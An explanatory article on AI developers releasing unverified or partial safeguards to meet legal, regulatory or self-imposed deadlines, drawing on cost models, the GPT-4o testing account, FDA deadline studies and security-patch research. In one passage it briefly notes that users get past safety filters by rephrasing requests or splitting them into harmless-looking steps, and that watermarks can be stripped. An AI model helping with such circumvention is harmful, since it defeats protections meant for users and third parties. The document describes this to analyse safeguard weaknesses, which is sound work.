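# Shipping incomplete AI safeguards to meet public or regulatory deadlines

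## What counts as an incomplete safeguard, and what kinds of deadline do developers face?

Developers of AI systems add safeguards to their products, such as filters that block dangerous requests, age checks, alerts to parents, and invisible watermarks that let software recognise generated pictures. Many of these safeguards now have deadlines. A law takes effect, a ministry gives a company three days to answer a letter, or a company facing a lawsuit tells the public that a protection will arrive within a month. If the deadline comes before anyone has shown that the safeguard works, the developer must either miss it or release something unfinished.

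Such cases are easy to find but hard to interpret. Records usually show that the developer was under pressure to meet a deadline and that the safeguard had a defect, but they seldom include evidence that one caused the other. Safeguards developed without time pressure also have defects, so a defect alone doesn't show that the deadline was responsible.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, defines a safeguard as a protective measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". A filter that was meant to prevent harm but stops nothing is still a safeguard under this definition, so users cannot judge a safeguard's effect from its existence alone. Verification is testing that shows a safeguard does what its developer claims, in the form users receive. It is independent when someone other than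 the developer does the testing.

### Three defects

A released safeguard is incomplete if it doesn't cover all the people or products it is meant for, often fails where it does apply, or has never been verified. A single safeguard can have all three defects, but they need different repairs.

Gaps in coverage are the easiest to overlook, because announcements of safeguards rarely dwell on who is left out. OpenAI offered parental controls to all ChatGPT users in September 2025, but *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the added content protections applied only to teenagers whose accounts were linked to a parent's.

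Unreliability is the more familiar defect. Bengio and colleagues describe users who get harmful answers from a protected model by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and note that people can often remove or alter the watermarks on generated content. A safeguard's failure rate depends on who is using the system. A filter may catch nearly every request from careless users but very few from determined ones, so a failure rate means little unless we know which kind of user the testers imitated.

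A safeguard is also incomplete if nobody has tested it in its final form. It may be excellent, but neither the developer nor the public can know, and earlier tests of its parts can't tell them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes attacks on all of a system's safeguards combined from attacks on individual components. A classifier that did well alone in a laboratory may do worse in a product with new features and millions of users. Even a developer who wants to check has no standard to test against. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies.

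### Coverage times detection

A simple product captures the combined effect of the defects in coverage and reliability:

**protection = coverage × detection rate**

Coverage is the share of relevant cases the safeguard applies to. The detection rate is the share of covered cases in which the safeguard acts when it should.

In a hypothetical example, a company builds a system that alerts parents when a teenager's conversation suggests a crisis. In one month, its teenage users have 1,000 such crises, 600 of them on accounts the system covers, so coverage is 60%. The system detects 480 of those 600, a detection rate of 80%. Protection is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, or 48% of all crises. Parents are not alerted to the other 520, because 400 occurred on accounts the system didn't cover and 120 went undetected.

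The company could truthfully advertise a detector that catches four crises in five, even though more than half of all crises pass without an alert. Expanding coverage would help more than improving the detector. The existing detector would catch 80% of all crises if it ran on every account, while a perfect detector on the current accounts would catch only 60%.

Coverage should be measured as the share of crises that fall on linked accounts, not the share of accounts that are linked. Suppose 60% of teenagers have linked accounts, but mostly in families where parent and child already get on. If only 30% of crises fall on those accounts, protection drops to 24%, even though the software hasn't changed. When verification is missing and the company has never measured its detector in use, it can say only that protection is somewhere between zero and 60%, assuming 60% coverage.

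The 48% figure also doesn't account for false alarms. An alert that fired at every conversation would have a detection rate of 100%, but parents would soon stop reading it. Even a correct alert doesn't guarantee that anyone acts in time, so the safeguard prevents at most 48% of the harm.

### From announcement to independent verification

A safeguard passes through several stages, and loose reporting tends to run them together as "introduced" or "in place".

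| Stage | What has happened | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The developer has said what it will build, often with a date | Whether the safeguard will exist, and in what form |
| Partly rolled out | Some users, countries or products have it | When the rest will get it |
| Available to all | Every user can have it | How many cases it covers, and how often it acts |
| Tested by the developer | The developer has measured it in its released form | Whether outsiders would find the same |
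| Verified independently | Someone else has tested it, or examined the developer's evidence | Whether the result still holds after the next update or the next trick |

Developers under pressure usually release a safeguard before testing it, but they don't have to. They can test it, and invite others to test it, before any user sees it. A safeguard that is available to all users also falls well short of full coverage if they have to switch it on.

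The AI Security Institute recommends a sequence that puts much more of the work before release. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, for instance that they must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use and gathers evidence that they are sufficient, which third parties either produce or assess. It also makes a plan for regular retesting, because new ways around safeguards keep appearing. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the stated requirements. This written justification resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

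A deadline usually applies to a stage well before the end of this sequence, mostly because the early stages are easier to check. A minister or a journalist can establish within minutes whether a setting exists or a company has published a document. Measuring a detection rate requires test cases, testers with access and, for some safeguards, a period of real use. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the evaluation organisation METR, report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before a model's release. That figure is for whole models, not single safeguards, but it gives an idea of how long careful testing takes. There is also no agreed pass mark, so whoever sets the deadline finds it easier to require that a safeguard exist than to require a level of performance.

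In one case, the EU has tried to require that safeguards work. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The Irish law firm William Fry (2026) explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* that the ban covers a system built for another purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. A provider that switched on a weak filter on December 1 would still be in breach.

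### Four kinds of date

A **statutory date** is set by a legislature, applies to a whole class of companies at once and is known well ahead. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), and the Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *2 december* (2026), counts ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot among them. Companies that miss the deadline can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Fines for breaching the new ban on intimate images can reach €35 million or 7%, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). A company cannot negotiate a statutory date on its own, but a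 legislature can move it for everyone, as happened when an amending law gave older systems the extra four months.

A **regulator's ultimatum** is a demand to one company, usually made after harm has begun, with a deadline of days. On January 2, 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to the social network X, where users were publishing sexualised images they had made with the chatbot Grok. The ministry told X to stop the material at once, audit how Grok handles prompts and generates images, and report on the fixes within 72 hours (Sinha, 2026, *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*). It warned that X could lose its exemption from liability for what users post, under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act (quoted by Rediff in *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content*, 2026). Losing the exemption could cost X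 far more than a fine, but the loss would not be automatic. The ministry then gave X two more days, and X met the new deadline by replying on January 7. Officials reportedly found little in the reply about specific changes to Grok and sent a second notice (Outlook Business, *Grok Content Concerns*).

With a **public promise date**, the developer sets both the requirement and the deadline. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that parents would be able to link accounts with their teenagers "within the next month", as part of a 120-day plan. Engadget noted in *OpenAI is adding parental controls to ChatGPT* that the promise followed a lawsuit against the company. It is less clear whether the lawsuit led to the controls, since OpenAI wrote in the same post that it had begun building such tools earlier in the year. The post set no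 penalty for lateness. A developer that misses its own date risks bad headlines and awkward questions from judges and legislators, and it can limit that risk by promising little. OpenAI promised that certain functions would exist but gave no figure for how often the distress alerts would be right.

A **voluntary international commitment** is a deadline that governments and companies agree on. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework is a policy on the severe risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit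 2024* (2024), applies that deadline only to publication. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds, but the text sets no date by which they must show they can honour this much heavier commitment. The text also sets no penalties, so a company that publishes late loses little beyond its standing with governments.

A voluntary deadline can become a legal one. The safety frameworks that companies voluntarily promised in Seoul are now legally required of large developers in California under SB 53. Kodama and Chen put the maximum penalty at one million dollars per violation, and the law also punishes developers that publish a framework and then fail to follow it.

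### Shipping a safeguard early and shipping a model early

Much writing on AI safety concerns another kind of haste, in which a company cuts short the testing of a new model because a rival is about to release one. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. When every company reasons this way, they enter a race to the bottom, each lowering its precautions to keep up with the others.

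When a company rushes to release an untested model, the pressure comes from a competitor, and the model itself is the source of the danger. If the company waits, the public goes without a new product but faces no new risk from it. An external deadline for a safeguard normally concerns a product that people already use, and they go on using it unprotected while the company waits. Delaying an untested safeguard may therefore be reckless, even though delaying an untested model is cautious. The comparison changes if the company could withdraw the product until the safeguard is ready, but competition then becomes a factor again because users may leave for a rival in the meantime.

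Safety frameworks commonly make a model's release conditional on its safeguards. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, stronger protections must be in place before release. The launch date, which depends on a rival's timetable, then becomes the deadline for the safeguard. Competition can also lower the standard that a safeguard has to meet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office and signatories of the EU code discussed "marginal-risk" clauses at a July 2026 meeting. Under these clauses, a developer may consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors do so. The AI Office told the signatories that they could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and under proper procedures.

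## Why would a developer release a safeguard before checking that it works?

Releasing an untested safeguard may be a careful developer's best option if being late would hurt it badly and people are unlikely to notice a defect, even when users would be better off if it waited. The short calculation below uses hypothetical numbers to show when this happens.

### The developer's calculation

Suppose a deadline is close and the developer can either release now or verify first and miss the date. Its choice depends on these quantities:

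- L is what missing the date costs the developer, for example in fines or bad headlines.
- F is what it costs the developer if someone exposes a defect after release.
- d is the chance that someone exposes a defect, if there is one.
- q₀ is the chance of a defect without verification, and q₁ is the chance that remains if the developer verifies the safeguard and repairs what it finds.

Releasing now has an expected cost of q₀ × d × F. Waiting costs L for certain, plus a smaller expected cost of q₁ × d × F. Releasing now is therefore cheaper when

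**L > (q₀ − q₁) × d × F**

Suppose L = 10, F = 100, q₀ = 0.5 and q₁ = 0.1. If outsiders have a 20% chance of exposing a defect, the right side is 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8, which is less than 10, so the developer releases. If the chance is 50%, the right side is 20 and the developer waits. The decision switches at d = 0.25. The safeguard is equally likely to be defective in both cases, so the decision changes only because outsiders are more likely to expose a defect.

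A harsher penalty for lateness gives the developer more reason to release an unverified safeguard. If the penalty L rises from 10 to 30, the developer releases it unless the chance of exposure is above 75%.

Confidence has a similar effect. A developer that estimates q₀ at 0.15 instead of 0.5 expects verification to remove very little risk, so even at d = 0.5 the right side is only 2.5. Its estimate may be wrong, but it would have to run the tests to find out.

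### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is harm to users that the developer doesn't bear. Suppose a defective safeguard does 50 units of harm to the people who rely on it, whether or not anyone exposes the defect. At d = 0.2, the developer saves 2 units by releasing now (its expected loss is 10 instead of 12). But skipping verification raises the chance of a defect by 40 percentage points, which adds an average of 20 units of harm to users, ten times what the developer saves. Users may also be harmed while they wait without protection, and if that harm is large enough, an early release is better for them too.

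The calculation also leaves out competitive pressure, which doesn't always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI risks could lead to catastrophe, notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. The calculation considers only two options, but real developers can also release to a small group first, or switch off the risky feature until the safeguard is ready.

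Finally, the calculation treats d as fixed, although a developer can influence how easily outsiders find its defects. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The vendor's expected penalty is roughly the size of the penalty times the chance of harm times the chance that usable evidence of the harm comes to light, the same structure as q × d × F. Extra openness costs money and makes enforcement more likely, so the vendor provides only as much as its customers' purchasing rules require.

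In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, switching vendors is expensive for customers and nobody carries out independent audits. The vendor's spending then cuts the chance of harm from 60% to 37%, although eliminating it would be best for society. They call this outcome "proxy compliance", meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but does too little about the harm. Their model shows that this behaviour can be rational, but it includes no data on how often real vendors behave this way.

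### Why lateness is easier to see than poor quality

In the inequality, F is multiplied by a chance of exposure and L isn't, because everyone notices a missed deadline but a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a parent who receives no alert can't tell whether the child is fine or the detector missed something.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks and is paid according to what the employer can measure. Their model predicts that raising the reward for one task makes the worker do more of it and neglect the others. A factory that pays by the piece gets more pieces, but they may be worse if quality is hard to check. If the factory can guarantee quality, workers may abuse the shared machines instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss a proposal to pay teachers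 according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and give up on curiosity and creative thinking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for every other task that competes with it for the worker's attention. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, even when good measures of output exist.

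A deadline rewards punctuality much as piece rates reward volume. If nobody can measure how well a safeguard works, a heavy penalty for lateness will tend to make developers put less effort into checking it. By this reasoning, a regulator that can't yet test safeguards should be cautious about punishing delay.

The analogy is limited because Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on the tasks competing for the same attention, and a rich company can hire more testers without taking anyone off the work needed to meet the deadline. Extra testers help less, though, when a test needs weeks of real use. The paper is also theoretical, so it doesn't establish that deadlines lower quality in practice. Researchers have looked for that effect elsewhere, such as in drugs that regulators approve just before a deadline.

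### Satisfying a vague law with a visible structure

Measuring quality is harder still when the law doesn't define it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in American workplaces after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Many created something visible, such as a new office, post or grievance procedure. *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, lists three features of a law that lead to this response: ambiguous terms, regulation of procedures, and weak enforcement.

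This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts a structure that looks like obedience to the law but may do little about the problem the law was meant to solve. If an employer's structure survives a legal challenge, or never faces one, other employers copy it. Courts may then treat the structure as evidence of reasonable effort, in which case the companies subject to the law have helped decide what it requires.

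Some evidence suggests that courts do this. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* analyses a representative sample of federal judges' opinions in employment discrimination cases from the 35 years after the Act. Some judges inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had such structures, without examining how the structures worked, and employers had a marked advantage in those cases. This reasoning may not have decided the cases, because judges may have used it more often when the employee's claim was already weak. Courts have also held some employers liable despite their grievance procedures.

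Edelman's account fits AI safeguards fairly well. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review that applies her ideas to financial regulation, names the lack of clear outcome measures as one cause of symbolic compliance, and AI safeguards have no agreed pass mark. A parental control panel or a published safety framework is also a visible structure, and the developer avoids the cost of lateness (L) as soon as it exists. If a court later accepts its existence as reasonable effort, the cost of an exposed defect (F) also falls, and the developer has even less reason to check that the safeguard works.

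All of this can happen in good faith, since managers may believe that a grievance procedure or a control panel helps. Some of them may be right. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another review of Edelman's work, examines when symbolic structures might become effective. Engineers can still improve a control panel that works badly at launch.

### Sell first, fix later

Software companies have long released products with known faults and fixed them later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, working paper 2003, journal version 2006) explains why this is profitable. Writing a patch has a fixed cost, but copying it costs almost nothing. If a patch costs $100,000 to write, that is $100 per customer with 1,000 customers, but ten cents with a million. A carmaker that has to spend $100 repairing each car gets no such saving. The software company therefore has an incentive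 to release early with more bugs and fix them once it has more customers.

A software company can release too late as well as too early. In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers gain from having a useful product sooner, even a faulty one. In the 2003 version, which includes a competitor, the company with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs at first. Its customers still get greater value because they can use the product sooner and receive better support.

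Some of the reasons for releasing software early and fixing it later also apply to safeguards. A developer that runs its AI system on its own servers can update a filter for every user at once, so fixing it is even easier than fixing software that customers must patch themselves. A filter that stops half of all dangerous requests today may also be more useful than a better one released in three months.

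Cheap repairs lower a developer's costs, but they don't justify releasing a safeguard early when a repair can't undo the harm. When a spreadsheet crashes, the user loses some work, and a patch prevents the next crash. When a filter lets through a sexualised image of a real person, a better filter next week won't remove the copies that others have saved. A later fix also can't make up for an alert that should have reached a parent during a child's crisis.

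Developers also tend to learn about bugs in ordinary software because users notice crashes and complain. Safeguard failures can stay hidden for longer, because a person who gets a dangerous answer out of a chatbot by rephrasing the question has no reason to report it. A developer who plans to fix defects later therefore needs some way to find them.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

The best-known account of hurried safety testing at an AI developer dates from 2024. It concerns checks on a whole model before a product launch, not the release of a single safeguard to meet a legal deadline, but it is useful here because it includes the views of people on both sides of the decision.

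In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The newspaper cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." The protocol came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for catching catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week.

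A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the evaluations had taken one week and the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. She also said it had committed to allowing more time in future.

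Other testing lasted longer. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), says that more than 100 outside testers probed successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. Some of that testing took place after the model's public release. OpenAI published the report on August 8, about three months after the launch.

Both sides therefore agree that the launch date compressed the tests, but they disagree about whether this mattered. Neither the insiders nor OpenAI described a danger that a longer test would have caught. The insiders had expected the model to pass, but many employees were dismayed that the company treated the protocol as an afterthought. In the calculation, this is a case of low q₀, where people expect a pass and so see little to gain from another week of testing. The calculation omits the fallback, which was sensible because it meant that a bad result wouldn't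 have forced OpenAI to choose between a dangerous launch and a missed date.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The episode also suggests that this separation may not be enough, because OpenAI had a separate preparedness team that still had to work to the launch date.

### What pushes developers to wait

Several forces make a developer more likely to verify first, mostly by raising d or F.

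Staff dissent raises the chance of exposure, because employees know about defects that outsiders can't see. The public learned of the compressed GPT-4o tests only because insiders talked. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. In June, several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements, which keep the chance of exposure low, so that they could warn the public about risks. The dissent didn't delay GPT-4o, but OpenAI promised more time for later tests.

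Liability raises F if courts allow it, but for ordinary software they mostly haven't. The New Republic's *Bad Code* describes how American courts let software companies use their licences to disclaim almost all liability for defects, and links this to the industry's "fix-it-later" culture. Burnat and Davidson find that liability tied to the harm itself gives a vendor reason to reduce harm even where inspections are weak, which is one argument for using such liability alongside audits.

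A developer that advertises its safety has more reputation to lose from an exposed defect than one that never claimed much. According to an undated article in the trade publication Datamation, some software companies would suffer serious financial damage if their products were insecure, because customers buy from them for their security. Others have taught customers to expect little security, and leave them to bear the consequences.

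Customers can also leave, though this threat weakens once they depend on the product. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a business that has built an AI system into its work monitors the vendor less, because it can do little about the problems it finds if switching is too expensive. Many of the people a safeguard is meant to protect aren't customers, so they can't threaten to leave. For example, someone whose photograph a Grok user turned into a sexualised image may never have had an X account.

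## Do deadlines make safety decisions worse? Evidence from medicines and software

The best evidence on whether deadlines make safety decisions worse comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Researchers have compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The evidence from software is thinner because researchers have counted faulty security fixes, but the counts don't show how many were caused by haste.

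### The review clock

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would work to a deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes this "review clock", which starts when a company submits its application. The FDA at first had six months to review a priority drug (one that offers a significant improvement or treats a disease with no satisfactory alternative) and twelve months for any other. A 1997 law cut the twelve months to ten.

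The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine in ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once it missed a drug's deadline, that drug could no longer count towards the annual target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry.

This arrangement suits a statistical test unusually well because one agency makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times, and every application has its own deadline. The deadline didn't exist before 1992 and moved in 1997, so researchers can check whether the agency's behaviour changed with it. They can also use records to see which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. AI doesn't offer comparable data yet, because developers have released far fewer safeguards, the safeguards do different jobs, and many of the deadlines happened only once.

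### Approvals in the last two months

*Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drug approvals clustered in the two months before the review deadline, and that the drugs in this cluster later had more safety problems. Carpenter and three other political scientists extended the work in 2012 with more years of data.

Carpenter and colleagues measured the clustering in their 2012 paper, using 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. They estimated an approval rate for each month of review, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it hasn't already done so. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four, and by month eight it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, the rate had been lower in month six than in month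 four or month eight. Other drugs had a peak in month twelve when their deadline was twelve months, and in month ten after the deadline changed to ten months. The month-ten peak was less distinct, because the rate was only about twice that of month eleven and the difference could be due to chance. Still, it is hard to see what besides the deadline would make the peak move.

The safety results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For rare events, a ratio of 5 means the event is roughly five times as likely in the first group, which here is the drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before their deadline.

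| Later event | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study | 95% interval, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.92 | about 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.27 | about 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Dosage form discontinued | 3.3 | 1.54 | about 0.8 to 2.9 |

The confidence intervals, calculated here from the standard errors in the 2012 paper, are wide, as they were in 2008. The odds of withdrawal for a near-deadline drug could be anywhere from slightly higher than for other drugs to thirty times as high. The result for discontinued dosage forms was no longer statistically significant in 2012. Discontinuation was the weakest sign of danger anyway, because companies also drop dosage forms that sell badly.

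The later problems could reflect differences between the drugs rather than the effect of the deadline, if easy cases are approved early and hard cases take longer. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, how many drugs already existed for the disease, the company's earlier approvals and the year of submission. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same point in the review before the law existed, and got similar results. The comparison addresses this possibility better than the adjustments do, but neither can rule out the effect of unmeasured differences.

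The paper also suggests that hurried reviewers might spend less time on a drug's label and seek less outside advice. The FDA usually settles the label, which includes doses and warnings, at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried that the agency was rushing to finalise labels. The agency was also less likely to consult an outside advisory committee about a drug after the law set deadlines. Among drugs with a deadline, those approved in the last two months before it seemed the least likely to go to a committee, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models. If this explanation is right, the FDA may have approved much the same drugs as it would have with more time, but with worse instructions for using them.

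These findings don't mean that the 1992 law made medicines more dangerous overall. The study compares drugs within the deadline system, and the same law paid for extra reviewers and brought useful drugs to patients sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the law may have done more good than harm.

### The dispute over the data

The FDA challenged the 2008 study within months, pointing out errors in its data. Carpenter conceded some of them in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, but said the agency's own records also contained errors. He admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings".

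*Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, from KFF Health News, gives corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, meaning a black-box warning or a withdrawal, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs. The original rates were 14% and 3%, so the correction lowered the risk for drugs approved near a deadline from almost five times that of other drugs to three times. Carpenter maintained that his conclusion stood.

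The 2012 paper met the same objection. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli write in *Time Enough for Safety* that it omits obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could produce the same pattern) and that its data contain several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study on the agency's behalf. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their results vary slightly with the statistical model, but report that near-deadline drugs were not significantly safer in any version.

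Such a dispute can last because severe problems are rare. At the corrected rates, about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others had severe problems, so reclassifying a few drugs or adding a control variable can change whether the result is significant. Nardinelli also had his agency's decisions to defend, and Carpenter had his own published finding. The clustering of approvals before deadlines is well established. The extra harm is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and better data may show no such effect.

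### December, month-ends and holidays

A different research group found a similar pattern around dates that no law had set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers thousands of drug approvals from the US, the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the US and 21% in the other places combined, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Regulators also approved roughly 50% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in the first or middle ten.

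In the week before Thanksgiving, approvals rise in the US but not elsewhere. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rise in the week before Lunar New Year, with no similar rise in the US or the EU. Cohen and colleagues know of no formal December quota at any of these regulators, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. They conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a natural break.

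Drugs approved in the December rush had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year, in both US and EU data. Drugs approved at the end of a month had a similar excess. With these stricter controls, the US estimate for December is only weakly significant, while the EU estimate is stronger. Drugs the FDA approved just before Thanksgiving also had more adverse effects, but drugs European regulators approved that week did not. The excess also grew with the size of the rush. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reported adverse effects.

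Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Popularity.** A widely used drug collects more reports however safe it is. The US results held after they controlled for the size of each drug's market.
- **Harder cases.** Regulators might leave difficult drugs until the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel than others, either chemically or in the way they act on the body, and controlling for disease and priority status made no difference.
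- **Strategic companies.** A company with a risky drug might time its application to land in a busy December. Drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more adverse effects than others, so the companies' timing doesn't explain the excess.

They also use the excess to estimate 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but this estimate deserves little weight. The lower figure starts with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports per drug. An excess of 20% gives some 18,500 extra reports, of which 7.6% concern deaths. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug did harm, and they attribute the entire excess to haste. They also leave out the patients whom the drugs helped. If regulators are generally too cautious, faster reviews could do more good than harm, although that would be a reason to relax standards all year.

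A tired official may approve a drug instead of rejecting it because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, everyone can count approvals at once, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. The same imbalance favoured early release in the developer's calculation, where lateness was visible and defects were hidden. The December surge suggests that abolishing legal deadlines wouldn't end the rush, because people hurry even to meet dates that carry no penalty.

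### Two ways to undo a rush

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to spread approvals more evenly over the year, for example by barring a regulator from approving more than twice as many drugs in one month as its monthly average over the previous eleven months. The second is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a year-end, month-end or long holiday would wait for one more review, say in early January, before companies could sell them.

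The suggested cap might achieve little in the US. December's 15% share is about 1.95 times the average of the other months, so a typical American December would fall just under the limit. In the other countries combined, December has almost three times the average, so the cap would have more effect there. A cap could also push the rush into November or delay a drug that was ready.

The holding tank addresses the problem more directly, since it restores the scrutiny that the rush may have removed. Patients would wait a few weeks longer for drugs that turn out to be fine. Cohen and colleagues call both ideas imperfect but cheap, and they had no data from a regulator that had tried either.

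### Faulty security patches

Security patches resemble AI safeguards more closely than drugs do. Developers often write patches under pressure to protect people already using the product, and can correct them later. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes for about 3,100 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They estimate that about 7% of fixes did not completely fix the vulnerability and about 5% introduced a new error.

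To get these figures, they looked for vulnerabilities that developers had fixed more than once. They found 682, but excluded 242 in which every change came within a day, since developers often deliver one fix in pieces. That left 440, or 14% of the total. They read a random 50 of these and judged that 26 involved an incomplete fix and 17 a harmful one; some involved both. Applying those proportions to the 14% gives the 7% and the 5%. The true rates are probably higher, because the search could find a second fix only if its description mentioned the first one or the vulnerability's official number.

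Developers took a median of about a month to correct patches that broke something and about six months to correct patches that left a security hole open. Most users have no reason to complain about an open hole, or about a failed safeguard, which may explain the difference. Woo (2025) warns that developers, too, may believe software is safe when a patch has only partly repaired it.

These figures don't show that haste was to blame. Li and Paxson cite earlier studies that found faults in 9% of ordinary bug fixes in one set of projects and in 15% to 25% in another, so security fixes may be no worse than routine ones. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes of incomplete fixes in Linux: the developer was misled by the superficial symptoms of a crash, ignored similar modules with the same flaw, or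 introduced an error after the fix. Time pressure isn't among them, though a hurried developer is presumably more likely to ignore similar modules.

The closest software equivalent to the FDA's review deadline is the disclosure deadline. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and names a date for making it public. Li and Paxson couldn't tell which developers had received a private warning, so their data can't show whether such dates make patches faster or worse. Developers had fixed 79% of the vulnerabilities by the time the public learned of them. Of the rest, about a quarter were still unfixed 30 days later. Developers prioritized severe flaws, fixing 88% of the most severe before disclosure but only 59% of the mildest. A proper test would compare the quality of patches finished just before a disclosure date with that of other patches, much as the drug studies did with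 approvals.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

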